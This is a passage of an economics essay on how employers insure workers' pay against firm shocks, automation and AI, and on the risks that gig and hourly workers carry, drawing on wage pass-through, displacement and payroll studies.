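Firms absorb nearly all of a transitory shock and most of a permanent one in every country with estimates for both. Even in the United States, where pay responds the most, a lasting 10 per cent fall in a firm's performance lowers pay by 1.4 per cent.

The Swedish figure is doubtful. It comes from a 2016 working paper, *Productivity Shocks, Long-Term Contracts, and Earnings Dynamics*. In a 2022 paper with the same title, Balke and Lamadon put the pass-through of lasting firm shocks in Sweden at 10 per cent. The two numbers may not measure exactly the same thing, but the newer one would put Sweden in the middle of the table and make the range 0.07 to 0.14. Balke and Lamadon also find that Swedish firms absorb about three quarters of lasting shocks to a worker's own productivity.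 If that is right, employers insure workers against some risks unrelated to the firm's performance.

Insurance differs between workers in the same country. In Italy, pass-through was much lower for workers who were probably more risk-averse, judging by a separate household survey. Guiso and Pistaferri also give values of 0.187 for managers and 0.142 for workers in places where many firms default on their loans. Neither is comparable with the average of 0.07, because both start from a reference worker, one of the less risk-averse, whose pass-through is already 0.11. Only about 1 per cent of the sample were managers, and according to the original paper the estimate for them is too imprecise for reliable conclusions. The estimate for places with many defaults also has a high standard error.

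Larger data sets more firmly support the idea that well-paid people carry more of the firm's risk. In Norway, pass-through is twice as high for the wealthiest tenth of workers as for the poorest tenth, perhaps because people with savings need less insurance from an employer. In *Earnings Dynamics and Firm-Level Shocks*, Friedrich, Laun and colleagues (2019) followed about 1.6 million Swedish men and found that permanent shocks to a firm affect the wages of college-educated workers much more than those of other workers.

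These small effects accumulate. Friedrich and colleagues estimate that the variance of wages among college-educated men aged 55 would be 32.5 per cent lower if firms passed none of their shocks on to workers.

### Counting the people who lose their jobs

Low-paid workers appear to have the best insurance in the estimates so far, but most of these estimates describe people who kept their jobs. Guiso and colleagues studied the pay of stable employees, so they dropped anyone who worked part-time, changed position or employer, or worked less than twelve months of the year. These exclusions removed nearly half of their original worker records. A firm that kept wages steady but dismissed a tenth of its staff would appear to insure its workers very well in such data.

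They checked whether people who changed employer made a difference, and pass-through fell slightly, to 0.053. But they treated each person's time at each firm as a separate case, so they did not count months without pay between jobs or a lower wage in the second job.

Friedrich and colleagues show that Swedish workers are more likely to leave a firm in the year the firm suffers a bad shock, and that moves to other employers stay higher for several years. College-educated men who leave mostly go straight to another job, while men with less education are about as likely to become unemployed as to change employer. Workers who move directly from a struggling firm to a new one see their wages grow faster than those who stay.

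This last finding means that the chance to leave is itself a kind of insurance, which a worker has without any promise from the employer. It also means that studies of people who stay understate how much permanent shocks would reduce pay if workers could not leave, because many of those facing the deepest pay cuts have already gone. Similarly, *Firm Dynamics and Earnings Risk* finds in Danish records that large earnings losses are more common in shrinking firms, partly because more people lose their jobs and partly because some who stay take large pay cuts.

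*Anatomy of the Pass-through of Productivity Shocks* (Munari, Xu and Zaloilo, 2025) divides French jobs into three groups by average pay and examines how wages, hours and separations in each group respond to changes in national unemployment. Hourly wages respond 2.6 times as strongly in the best-paid third as in the worst-paid third. But separations respond ten times as strongly in the worst-paid third as in the best-paid third, and hours 40 times as strongly, largely because hours in the best-paid third hardly change. Employers may be less able to insure workers against an aggregate shock like this than against trouble at a single firm. Still, the results show that someone who studied only wages could wrongly conclude that low-paid workers' incomes are safe.

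The most direct solution is to follow workers whether or not they keep their jobs. Meeuwis, Papanikolaou and Schmidt (2026), in *Risk Premia, Limited Firm Insurance, and Heterogeneous Earnings Risk*, did this for Americans who worked for listed companies between 1990 and 2019. They ranked people by pay within each firm and added up each person's earnings over the next several years, including any quarters in which the person earned nothing.

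A 10 per cent fall in a firm's productivity reduced later earnings by only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for the lower-paid 90 per cent of its workers, and by 1.5 to 2 per cent for the top few per cent. These effects are small, like the Italian ones, even with job losses included. The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Italian ones are based on value added rather than productivity.

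The average loss does not show how unevenly the loss is spread across workers. Among the lower-paid, bad years at the firm lead mainly to job losses rather than lower wages. Suppose a shock reduces average earnings by 0.5 per cent. Everyone might lose 0.5 per cent, or one worker in a hundred might lose half their income while the rest lose nothing. For a worker with a risk aversion of 3 who does not know who will be hit, the second case is as bad as a certain pay cut of about 1.5 per cent, three times the average loss.

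Meeuwis and colleagues also find that the insurance weakens when investors demand a higher return for bearing risk. Firms' shocks then have a larger effect on workers' earnings, especially among the lower-paid, and most of the increase comes from people who leave their employer. The result holds after controlling for recessions or economic growth. They explain it by treating a worker as an investment that pays the firm a return over years. When investors discount future returns more heavily, jobs that were barely worth keeping are no longer worth it, and a modest setback is enough to end them.

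In the model they fit to these American data, workers would need their consumption to rise permanently by more than 30 per cent to compensate for the earnings risk they still bear. Guiso and colleagues, using Italian data, estimate that the missing insurance is worth €6 a year. The estimates differ so much because the Italian one counts only the effect of the firm's shocks on the pay of workers who stay, while the American one also includes unemployment and lasting changes in a worker's own productivity. The American figure is probably too high for most households, because the model does not let anyone save or borrow.

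### What a lost job costs

Displaced workers often lose more earnings after they return to work than while they are unemployed. Pagano, drawing on a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, describes this lasting fall in earnings, which economists call scarring. General skills fade during unemployment, and knowledge that was useful only to the old employer loses its value. Future employers may also suspect that the old employer laid off its weaker staff.

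This suspicion should matter less when a whole plant closes, because good and bad workers alike lose their jobs. Pagano cites American research from 1991 that supports this. People dismissed individually were out of work for longer, and then earned less, than people whose plant had shut. Closures still do workers lasting harm, such as the 15 per cent fall in wages, mentioned earlier, after an employer's bankruptcy.

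The 55-year-old in the earlier example earns $50,000 a year and has human capital of about $427,000. If her firm suffers a lasting 10 per cent fall in value added and she keeps her job, she loses $350 a year at the Italian pass-through rate, or about $3,000 in human capital. If the firm goes bankrupt and her pay falls permanently by 15 per cent, she loses about $64,000, not counting any time out of work. Her expected loss from the two outcomes is the same if the second is about one-twentieth as likely as the first.

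Meeuwis and colleagues cite evidence that workers lose roughly twice as much in earnings after displacement in recessions as at other times. In their model, this is because fewer firms are hiring and the jobs on offer are worth less to both worker and employer, so a new employer has less room to insure the people it hires. Employers are also most likely to dismiss workers in recessions.

Job loss also affects spending and health. Households that cannot borrow cut their spending even when the loss of income is temporary. Pagano cites a study which found that men with long service were 50 to 100 per cent more likely to die in the year after losing their jobs than similar men who kept theirs. Twenty years later, their risk of death was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. In another study, people who became unemployed were more than twice as likely to develop clinical depression.

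### The decline since 1990

Job security seems to have weakened for a generation. Pagano used company records from many countries to estimate how much an unexpected change in a firm's sales affected its employment each year. The share of a sales shock that reached employment rose almost continuously, from about 20 per cent in 1990 to almost 40 per cent in 2010–13. A firm whose sales were 10 per cent below expectations would have cut about 2 per cent of its jobs in 1990 and nearly 4 per cent in 2010–13.

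The estimate counts hiring after good news as well as job cuts after bad news, so firms that expand faster than they used to could account for part of the rise. But the estimate fits the economist Kevin Hallock's 2009 account of the United States, in which layoffs had become more common and older men in private firms were staying in their jobs for less time.

Pagano considers five possible causes. One is financial crises, because a firm that cannot borrow is less able to keep staff through a bad year. About 33 per cent of sales shocks reached employment during banking crises and the year after them, compared with 27 per cent at other times. That difference is only weakly significant and far too small to explain a doubling.

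More generous unemployment benefits may have led firms to offer less security. The upward trend is strong only in countries where benefits came to replace a noticeably larger share of lost wages between 1988 and 2014. But governments may have raised benefits because jobs were becoming less secure, or crises may have caused both changes.

Changes in the law raise the same difficulty. Across 24 mostly rich countries, the rules on dismissing regular staff barely changed between the late 1980s and the early 2010s, but nearly all of the countries made it easier to hire people on temporary contracts. Spain did so in 1984, and the share of its employees on flexible contracts with low severance pay rose from 15.6 per cent in 1985 to 33.6 per cent in 1996. Firms can shed these workers just by letting their contracts run out. But Pagano notes that legislators may have relaxed the rules because firms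 under pressure could no longer keep to the old ones.

He has no direct test for the other two causes, globalisation and technology. Competition from imports reduced the profits that firms in rich countries could use to keep surplus staff, and companies that moved production abroad had weaker ties to their employees. Digital technology brought shocks that last longer than an ordinary slump. The Italian results show that firms insure workers less fully against lasting shocks than against temporary ones, so a shift towards lasting shocks would weaken the insurance even if employers behaved as before.

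Guiso and Pistaferri point to two further changes. Large listed companies have moved work to small suppliers, whose owners are less able to take on their workers' risk, and more pay now depends on results. Between the late 1970s and the 1990s, the share of American jobs with performance pay rose from 38 to 45 per cent, and from 45 to 60 per cent among salaried workers.

Pagano's series ends in 2013. Two American studies have later data but address different questions. Meeuwis and colleagues, using records from 1990 to 2019, find that the pass-through of firms' shocks to earnings varies considerably over time and peaks when financial markets are under strain. Talesara and Wickard, using data up to 2022, find that when a listed company's value added per worker temporarily rises by 1 per cent, wages rise by an average of just 0.03 per cent over the next six years. Employment also responds, and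 keeps growing as the wage response fades. They do not test whether either response has changed over time. But if the wage response has stayed this small while employment has become more sensitive to sales, firms have continued to smooth the pay of the people they keep and have become quicker to let others go.

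## Whether employers can insure workers against automation

A fall in sales hurts both a firm and its workers, but automation can raise the firm's profits while making some of its workers less useful to it. The firm then has less reason to protect those workers, even though it has more money to do so.

### How automation differs from a fall in sales

Employers absorb less of a lasting shock than of a temporary one, such as a slow season. Automation is a lasting shock, because software that can do a job this year can still do it next year, probably at a lower price. A worker whose skills have permanently lost their value may never bring in enough to repay the firm for its support.

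Automation also reaches many firms at once. If one bakery loses its largest customer and lays off bakers, they can look for work at another bakery. But when every insurance company buys software that handles claims, a dismissed claims clerk can't easily move to another insurer, because the others have stopped hiring clerks too. Competition also makes it harder for a firm to keep its staff, because its rivals' prices fall with their costs and it has to match those prices while still paying its old wage bill.

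The firm also has more to gain by breaking its promises when software can take over the work, because dismissing workers then raises profits, rather than just limiting losses as it does in a slump. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers described a similar temptation in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988). Workers accept unwritten promises from managers they trust, but an outsider who buys the company made none of those promises and can raise profits by cutting the pay or jobs that the old managers had protected. Shleifer and Summers argued that part of the gain from such takeovers is therefore a transfer from people who had relied on those promises.

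Software can also tempt a firm to break its promises to workers, even without a change of owner. A firm normally keeps its promises to protect its reputation, but if it never expects to hire another claims clerk, it has little reason to protect its reputation among them. It still has to consider its other staff, who may wonder whether it will automate their jobs next.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues model this conflict in *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (2020). When a firm innovates, its profits rise, but so does the chance that a skilled worker will not suit the new technology. In their data, the worst income losses fall mainly on workers who move to another employer.

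### The keep-or-dismiss rule applied to software

In Pagano's model, a firm keeps a worker through a bad period if the worker would lose more from dismissal, *l*, than the firm would lose by carrying on, *f*. Extending this rule to software is an inference, because Pagano did not write it with AI in mind. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Pagano leaves the wage out of both amounts, because whatever pay the firm saves, the worker loses. With software it is easier to count the wage on both sides, since the worker may find another job and the firm has to pay for the software. So let *l* be everything the worker loses, including pay, and let *f* be what the firm loses by employing the worker, wage included, compared with leaving the work undone. If software can do the work instead, the firm also gives up *a*, the amount the software would earn for it. The firm then keeps the worker only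 if

*l* > *f* + *a*.

Take the firm from the earlier example, which pays a flat $44,000 to a worker who brings in $66,000 in a good year and $36,000 in a bad one. In a bad year *f* is $8,000. Suppose the worker is ten years from retirement, would need six months to find another job, and would then earn 15 per cent less. With later years discounted at 3 per cent, dismissal would cost her about $74,500. The firm can spare her this loss for $8,000, so it keeps her. The firm also expects to profit from keeping her, because it makes $7,000 a year from her on average, which is worth about $53,000 over the nine remaining years.

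Suppose that software costing $20,000 a year can do the same work. In a bad year it would earn the firm $16,000, which is *a*, and adding *f*, which is $8,000, gives $24,000. In a good year *a* is $46,000 and *f* is minus $22,000, because the firm makes $22,000 on the worker, so the sum is again $24,000. The firm saves this amount, the wage minus the cost of the software, every year. Over ten years the saving is worth about $205,000, far more than the worker's $74,500, so the firm dismisses her.

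The rule favours dismissal if the firm can use the software for four years or more. With only three years of use, the firm would save less than the worker would lose, so the rule would favour keeping her. If the saving lasts all ten years, it needs to be only about $8,700 a year, a fifth of her wage, for the rule to favour dismissal.

The rule determines whether she keeps the job, but not who bears the loss. The firm could pay her $74,500 in severance, which would leave her no worse off, and still gain about $130,000. The employer could therefore continue to insure her after automation, through a payment on leaving instead of a steady wage. But the firm no longer needs her when the payment is due, and few people who took a job in 2015 would have known to ask for a contract clause covering language models.

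Competition can also use up the money. If rivals buy the same software and prices fall by the full saving, a firm that keeps the worker goes from an average annual profit of $7,000 to a loss of $17,000. A firm that replaces her still averages a $7,000 profit. Ten years of that profit are worth about $60,000, less than the severance she would need.

### What earlier technologies did to workers

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, give the best evidence on how workers bear such shocks. They compared the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They classed a technology as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the other tasks. They then used American earnings records for 1978 to 2016 to follow people in exposed jobs, including those who later changed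 employer or occupation.

Workers exposed to labour-saving technology earned less in the following years. More than half of the average loss came from workers who changed employer and took a large cut in earnings at the same time, so firms passed much of the shock on to workers through job separations. Losses were similar for young and old workers, and for high and low earners. That would limit adverse selection if an outside insurer offered cover, although workers may still have a good idea of how exposed their occupation is.

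Labour-augmenting technology hurt some workers too. Exposed occupations employed more people and new entrants earned more, but existing workers' earnings fell modestly, especially among older and better-paid people whose skills suited the previous technology. Other workers in the same industry gained from both kinds of technology. The gains were large enough to matter, but many went to people who had not been hurt.

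Technological change also increases the earnings that workers lose when they lose a job. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after displacement to it. They measured how much the demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation's online job advertisements between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with the later earnings of workers displaced from those occupations. In their summary of the research, they say the result comes from people who leave the fastest-changing occupations. These people no longer have the skills for the new jobs in their old line of work, so they take lower-paid work that uses the skills they have. In the rule, a technological shock raises *l* as well as the firm's gain from dismissal, so the workers whom firms have most reason to dismiss may also be the ones who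 most need insurance.

Those studies measure exposure by occupation and do not show which firms adopted the technology. James Bessen and colleagues looked at firms' spending on automation and what happened to their workers afterwards. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, summarise the findings as significant displacement and cumulative wage losses. Kogan and colleagues note that among production workers, older ones were harmed most.

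### AI and the jobs that employers do not fill

If generative AI worked in the same way, dismissals should rise in the jobs it can do. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the prominent example of Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and payroll records for the wider economy show a different pattern.

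*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees each month. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and divided them into five groups. They found no widespread job losses. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

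The exception was workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Since 2022, young workers already in these jobs have become less likely to leave their employers or lose their jobs, and the decline is at least as large as in other jobs. Base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and other jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence that exposed graduates in California face more layoffs.

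It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and when the researchers adjust for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers. AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

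Employment in exposed jobs also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed group and has since fallen by about 30, leaving it about 17 points below its earlier relative position. The gap is also much smaller in official survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample.

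Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared the pattern with earlier downturns. In official data on hiring and employment by industry, young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 per cent relative to what the trends for older workers and other industries would imply. The same calculation gives falls of about 15 per cent for the recession of 2001 and its aftermath and 18 per cent for that of 2008–09, neither of which AI can have caused. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those earlier periods, but appear not to have done so this time. Meng and Chen conclude that young people have less access to exposed jobs but that the data cannot show whether AI is responsible.

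Research on graduates is similarly divided. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) ranks college majors by the jobs their graduates usually take. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent for graduates in the most exposed majors, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak market for graduates.

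A broader estimate of white-collar employment also suggests that employers are hiring less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth between 2005 and 2019 would predict. The researchers write of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The estimate also depends on the old trend being a fair guide.

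None of this has pushed up unemployment much. The rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rate does not rule out a loss of insurance, because a graduate who wanted an office job and now works irregular shifts in a restaurant counts as employed.

So far, employers seem to be behaving like an insurance company that honours its existing policies but sells few new ones. People who already have jobs keep their pay and are less likely than before to lose their positions. People whom no firm hires get no steady wage in a bad year and no severance, and they never build up the work record that unemployment insurance requires. The number of people covered can fall a great deal even if firms keep all their commitments to existing staff. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces none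 of them, after ten years it insures only about 35 per cent as many people as it did.

Studies of pass-through, which start with people on a payroll, would miss this loss entirely. They could even find that insurance had improved.

### Whether firms automate too much

Replacing a worker may be the right choice for the economy even if the worker is uninsured. But some economists argue that the lack of insurance itself leads firms to automate more than they should.

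In Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's model, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe it, the problem is that displaced workers cannot borrow enough to support themselves until they find new work, and firms ignore the harm this does to workers. Suppose that automating a job costs the economy $10,000 this year, while the worker retrains, and adds $11,000 next year. A firm that can borrow at 3 per cent would see this as a gain, but a displaced worker who has $20,000 to live on this year and expects $40,000 next year would see it as a loss. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her this year as next, and the project returns only $1.10 next year for each dollar it costs this year. If she could also borrow at 3 per cent, she would spread her spending over both years and see the project as a gain too.

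In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the harm comes through lost sales. Workers are also customers, so each firm that replaces its staff reduces spending on everyone's products. It keeps the whole saving on wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales. Let *w* be the wage, *λ* the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and *η* the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. Each replaced worker then costs the industry

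*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

in sales. If *s* is the saving per replaced worker, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a measure of how quickly jobs become harder to automate, each firm replaces a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its staff. The firms together would earn most if each replaced only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

With a wage of $50,000 and software at $15,000, *s* is $35,000. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30 per cent of lost wages, *ℓ* is $17,500. In an industry of ten firms, each firm takes account of only $1,750 of this. If *k* is $70,000, each firm replaces 47.5 per cent of its workers, although all ten would make more profit if each stopped at 25 per cent. No firm can gain by holding back alone, and each would have a reason to break an agreement to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that taxes on profits and a universal basic income do not change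 the decision, but a tax on each automated job does. In this example, the tax would have to be $15,750.

In the formula, if insurance or another source replaced all of a displaced worker's income, *η* would be 1 and *ℓ* would be zero, and each firm's choice would match the one that is best for all firms together. The size of the effect is uncertain because the basic model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry and that wages do not adjust. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and still find that firms automate too much. But the model covers a single industry, so money that leaves it may support sales and jobs in another.

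Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that cannot insure themselves against losing the value of their skills. In this model, automation lowers total consumption when it makes retraining harder, wears out existing capital quickly and enriches few owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are large and ownership is broad. A rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two cases. Bayraktar does not claim that firms automate too much.

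### When AI makes workers worth keeping

The software in the dismissal example does everything the worker does, but most jobs combine many tasks, and AI may take over only some of them. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the effect on workers depends on which tasks it takes over. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39 per cent while their numbers have fallen by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 per cent while their numbers have grown by 175 per cent.

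Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, and left the harder work of reconciling accounts. Fewer people could do the remaining job, and those who could became more valuable. Scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left counting and shelving, which many more people could do. Autor and Thompson find that, across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation requires goes with an 18 per cent rise in its wages.

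This probably matters for insurance as well as pay, though Autor and Thompson do not study that question. A firm has more reason to keep an expert accounting clerk through a bad year than to keep someone whose job almost anyone can learn in a week, because the expert would be harder to replace. Suppose the worker in the earlier example brings in $90,000 a year with the help of AI, while software alone would bring in $50,000 and still cost $20,000. Then *f* is minus $46,000 and *a* is $30,000. The firm would lose $16,000 a year by dismissing her, so it would keep her even if it had not promised to.

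The payroll data partly fit this picture. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude to separate occupations in which it mostly does the work from those in which it mostly helps. Young people's employment fell in the first group and held steady or grew in the second, where workers over 40 did somewhat better.

AI can also increase the profits from which an employer pays for insurance. Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 to test what employers expect to do with such profits. They gave a random selection of the advisers experts' estimates of how much of their staff's work machines can do, from 57 per cent for auditors to 100 per cent for tax clerks. Most had guessed too low. Those told the estimates raised their forecasts of revenue and profit but expected almost no extra growth in wages. They did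 not change their plans to hire or dismiss people, or their job advertisements.

German tax advisers charge largely fixed fees, so competition does not force them to pass their savings on to customers, as it would in many other industries. Their workers are therefore about as well placed as any to share the gains, yet their employers plan to keep almost all of them. An employer that insures its staff might do the same, since a flat wage does not rise in good years. But the workers have no assurance that the employer will use the extra profit to protect them later. Brüll and colleagues also found that firms that already make regular use of AI plan fewer dismissals and fewer hires, a combination that also appears in the American payroll records.

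### Written promises and short-time work

An employer has least reason to keep an unwritten promise when software can replace the worker, so some unions have put the promise in writing. In 1960 the longshoremen's union on the American West Coast agreed to let employers mechanise the docks. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Because the agreement covered the whole coast, no port employer could undercut the others by refusing to pay. The agreement protected fully registered dockers but not the casual workers who hoped to become registered.

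The contracts that the Culinary Union won from Las Vegas casinos in 2023 provide for up to six months' notice of new technology, including AI, that threatens jobs, and for severance of $2,000 per year of service if it eliminates a worker's position. Someone with ten years' service would receive $20,000, a little over a quarter of what dismissal costs the worker in the earlier example. Notice can be worth as much as the severance, because a worker who finds a new job before the old one ends avoids the months without pay.

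Such clauses also force the firm to count some of the worker's loss when it decides whether to automate. In models of excessive automation, firms ignore that loss. But the clauses make employing people more expensive. In *What Should We Do After Work?* (2018), Estlund argues that the costs employment law adds to a job already encourage firms to use contractors or machines instead. A severance clause could similarly discourage firms from hiring new workers, and young people outside the firm have no vote on the contract.

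Short-time work shares the cost of keeping a job between the firm, the worker and the state. Under the German scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, a firm that is short of work cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state normally replaces 60 per cent of the lost take-home pay, or 67 per cent for parents. A childless employee whose hours and take-home pay fall by half therefore receives 80 per cent of the usual amount. The firm keeps a trained worker until demand recovers and pays only for the hours worked.

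The scheme covers only temporary shortages of work, and those caused by automation are usually lasting. To make the firm in the earlier example indifferent between the worker and the software, the state would have to pay it $24,000 a year, more than half her wage, for as long as she stayed. Subsidised hours could still give her time to retrain, if there is another job for her to move to.

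## Gig and task-based work: which risks the worker carries

Under *Kurzarbeit*, an employee whose firm is short of work still receives most of her usual pay, but a ride-hailing driver who waits an hour for a passenger earns nothing for that hour. The OECD (2018) describes a double risk for people who work by the task. Their income can stop as soon as demand drops, and they have less access than other workers to benefits that replace lost income. The firm pays neither for quiet periods nor for social contributions.

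### Five risks and who bears them

A gig worker's income may fall because customers want less work, or because the price of the work drops when a platform cuts its rates or more people offer the same service. The worker may also fall ill, a platform may close their account, or a client may stop calling. Even on a normal day, the worker isn't paid for time spent waiting between tasks.

A driver's weekly income can be written as

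*y* = *h* × *b* × *r*,

where *h* is the number of hours logged in, *b* the share of those hours spent on paid trips, and *r* the pay per busy hour. Someone who logs in for 40 hours, is busy for 60 per cent of them and earns $24 per busy hour makes $576 before the cost of the car. If the busy share falls to 50 per cent and the platform cuts its rate by a tenth, income falls by a quarter, to $432. Illness or a closed account reduces *h*, and the whole sum, to zero. An employer who pays a fixed wage for every hour at work protects the worker from changes in *b* and *r*.

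The table shows which risks the worker usually carries under four arrangements, though laws and contracts make many exceptions. Temporary work here means a job with a fixed end date.

| Risk | Employment | Temporary work | Platform work | Freelancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little work | Employer for salaried staff; hourly staff often lose hours | Employer until the contract ends, then the worker | Worker | Worker |
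| Falling prices | Mostly the employer | Employer until the contract ends | Worker, at rates the platform sets | Worker, from the next job on |
| Sickness | Employer, state and worker, in shares that depend on the law | The same, but often only until the contract ends | Worker | Worker |
| Losing access to work | Worker, with some help from severance or public benefits | Worker, on a date known in advance | Worker, often all at once | Worker, usually one client at a time |
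| Idle time between tasks | Employer | Employer during a contract, worker between contracts | Worker | Worker |

Temporary staff have job protection while their contract lasts. Boeri, Giupponi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Solo Self-Employment and Alternative Work Arrangements* that self-employed people lack even this protection. In the United States, employees have a right to unemployment insurance, paid sick days and compensation for injuries at work wherever a statute provides for them. According to the Economic Policy Institute, independent contractors had none of these rights in any US jurisdiction as of May 2022.

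Freelancers and platform drivers both bear the risk of falling prices, but freelancers can quote a price, while Uber drivers have no say over fares or the company's commission. A freelancer with ten equal clients loses a tenth of her income when one leaves, while a driver who relies on a single app can lose all of his income in a day.

### How many people do it, and how much their income varies

Platform work is common in the United States but seldom provides a full living. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012–2023*, by Andrew Garin, Emilie Jackson, Dmitri Koustas and Alicia Miller, counts platform workers using the forms on which companies report payments to contractors. These workers made up 3.2 per cent of the workforce in 2021. Before the pandemic, around 85 per cent of them had a regular job that provided their main earnings. Nearly all the growth in driving and delivery work since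 then has been among people who receive less than $20,000 a year from the platforms, before expenses.

Reporting rules may exaggerate that growth. From 2017, some large platforms reported only drivers who received more than $20,000, while most delivery companies had to report anyone who received $600 or more. A driver who switched from carrying passengers to delivering groceries in 2020 could therefore appear in the count for the first time without being new to platform work. The error could also run the other way if many drivers missing from the forms quit during the pandemic.

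Bank records show how much platform income varies from month to month. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Paychecks, Paydays, and the Online Platform Economy* (2016) follows the bank's customers who received money from any of 30 platforms between 2012 and 2015. Those who sold their labour, for example through Uber or TaskRabbit, had platform earnings in 56 per cent of months, and in those months the earnings made up a third of their income. For someone who works in 56 per cent of months and earns the same each time, the standard deviation of monthly platform income is about 89 per cent of its mean. Part of this variation is by choice, since people can stay at home when they don't need the money.

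Drivers have less control over how many others join them. The Institute's *The Online Platform Economy in 27 Metro Areas* (2019) found that the share of its sample earning money from transport platforms in a given month rose 20-fold between 2013 and 2018, while average monthly revenue fell by half. Some of the fall may be because newcomers drove fewer hours. But a platform that doesn't pay for waiting time has little reason to turn new drivers away, and each new driver makes the others wait a little longer.

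### Unstable pay in ordinary jobs

Many employees also have an unsteady income. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) combined records from a payroll company with deposits into Chase bank accounts for people who stayed in the same job. Pay changed almost every month for hourly workers, who make up 60 per cent of the American workforce. The median change was 9 per cent, and in a quarter of months the change was at least 21 per cent. Salaried workers' pay rarely changed, and when it did, it usually rose because of a bonus or commission.

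Hourly workers' pay varied mostly because their hours did, since their wage rates were steady. Ganong and colleagues found little sign that workers chose to vary their hours. Unpaid leave, childcare and the seasons explained only a small part of the swings. When people moved to a firm with less stable total hours, their own hours became less stable too. The estimates imply that swings in firms' total hours cause about half of a typical worker's volatility.

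These swings make workers' spending less steady, especially among those with little money in the bank, and lead more workers to quit. Ganong and colleagues infer from both effects that a typical hourly worker would give up 4 to 11 per cent of income for the stability of a typical salaried worker. For someone earning $35,000, that is $1,400 to $3,850 a year.

The Italian study found almost no pass-through of temporary shocks, but it could hardly have detected these swings, because ups and downs lasting a month or two largely cancel out in annual records. A firm can hold its hourly wage steady for years and still cut its staff's pay in a slow week by giving them fewer shifts.

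Someone who moves from shift work to gigs may lose much less income insurance than someone who leaves a salaried job to freelance. So far, AI has been linked to weaker hiring mainly in jobs that employ many graduates, where salaries are common. The people it pushes into freelancing may therefore lose more of this insurance than today's gig drivers did.

### Whether AI moves work out of firms

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. A business that buys work from outsiders has to find them, agree on a price, write a contract and check the result. If it needs the same kind of work every day, it can avoid repeating these steps by hiring an employee.

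Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents (software that acts on someone's behalf) could take over most of these steps at very low cost. An agent can request many quotes at once, negotiate with several suppliers and follow up on the work. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect large shifts in what firms do themselves and what they buy.

Their argument leaves out the insurance that an employer provides, which gives firms an advantage over markets. The worker in the earlier examples would accept a steady $42,430 or an uncertain income that averages $45,000. Suppose that managing an employee and paying for her idle time costs the firm *O* a year, and that finding and checking freelancers costs *T*. Buying the work by the task is then cheaper if

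45,000 + *T* < 42,430 + *O*.

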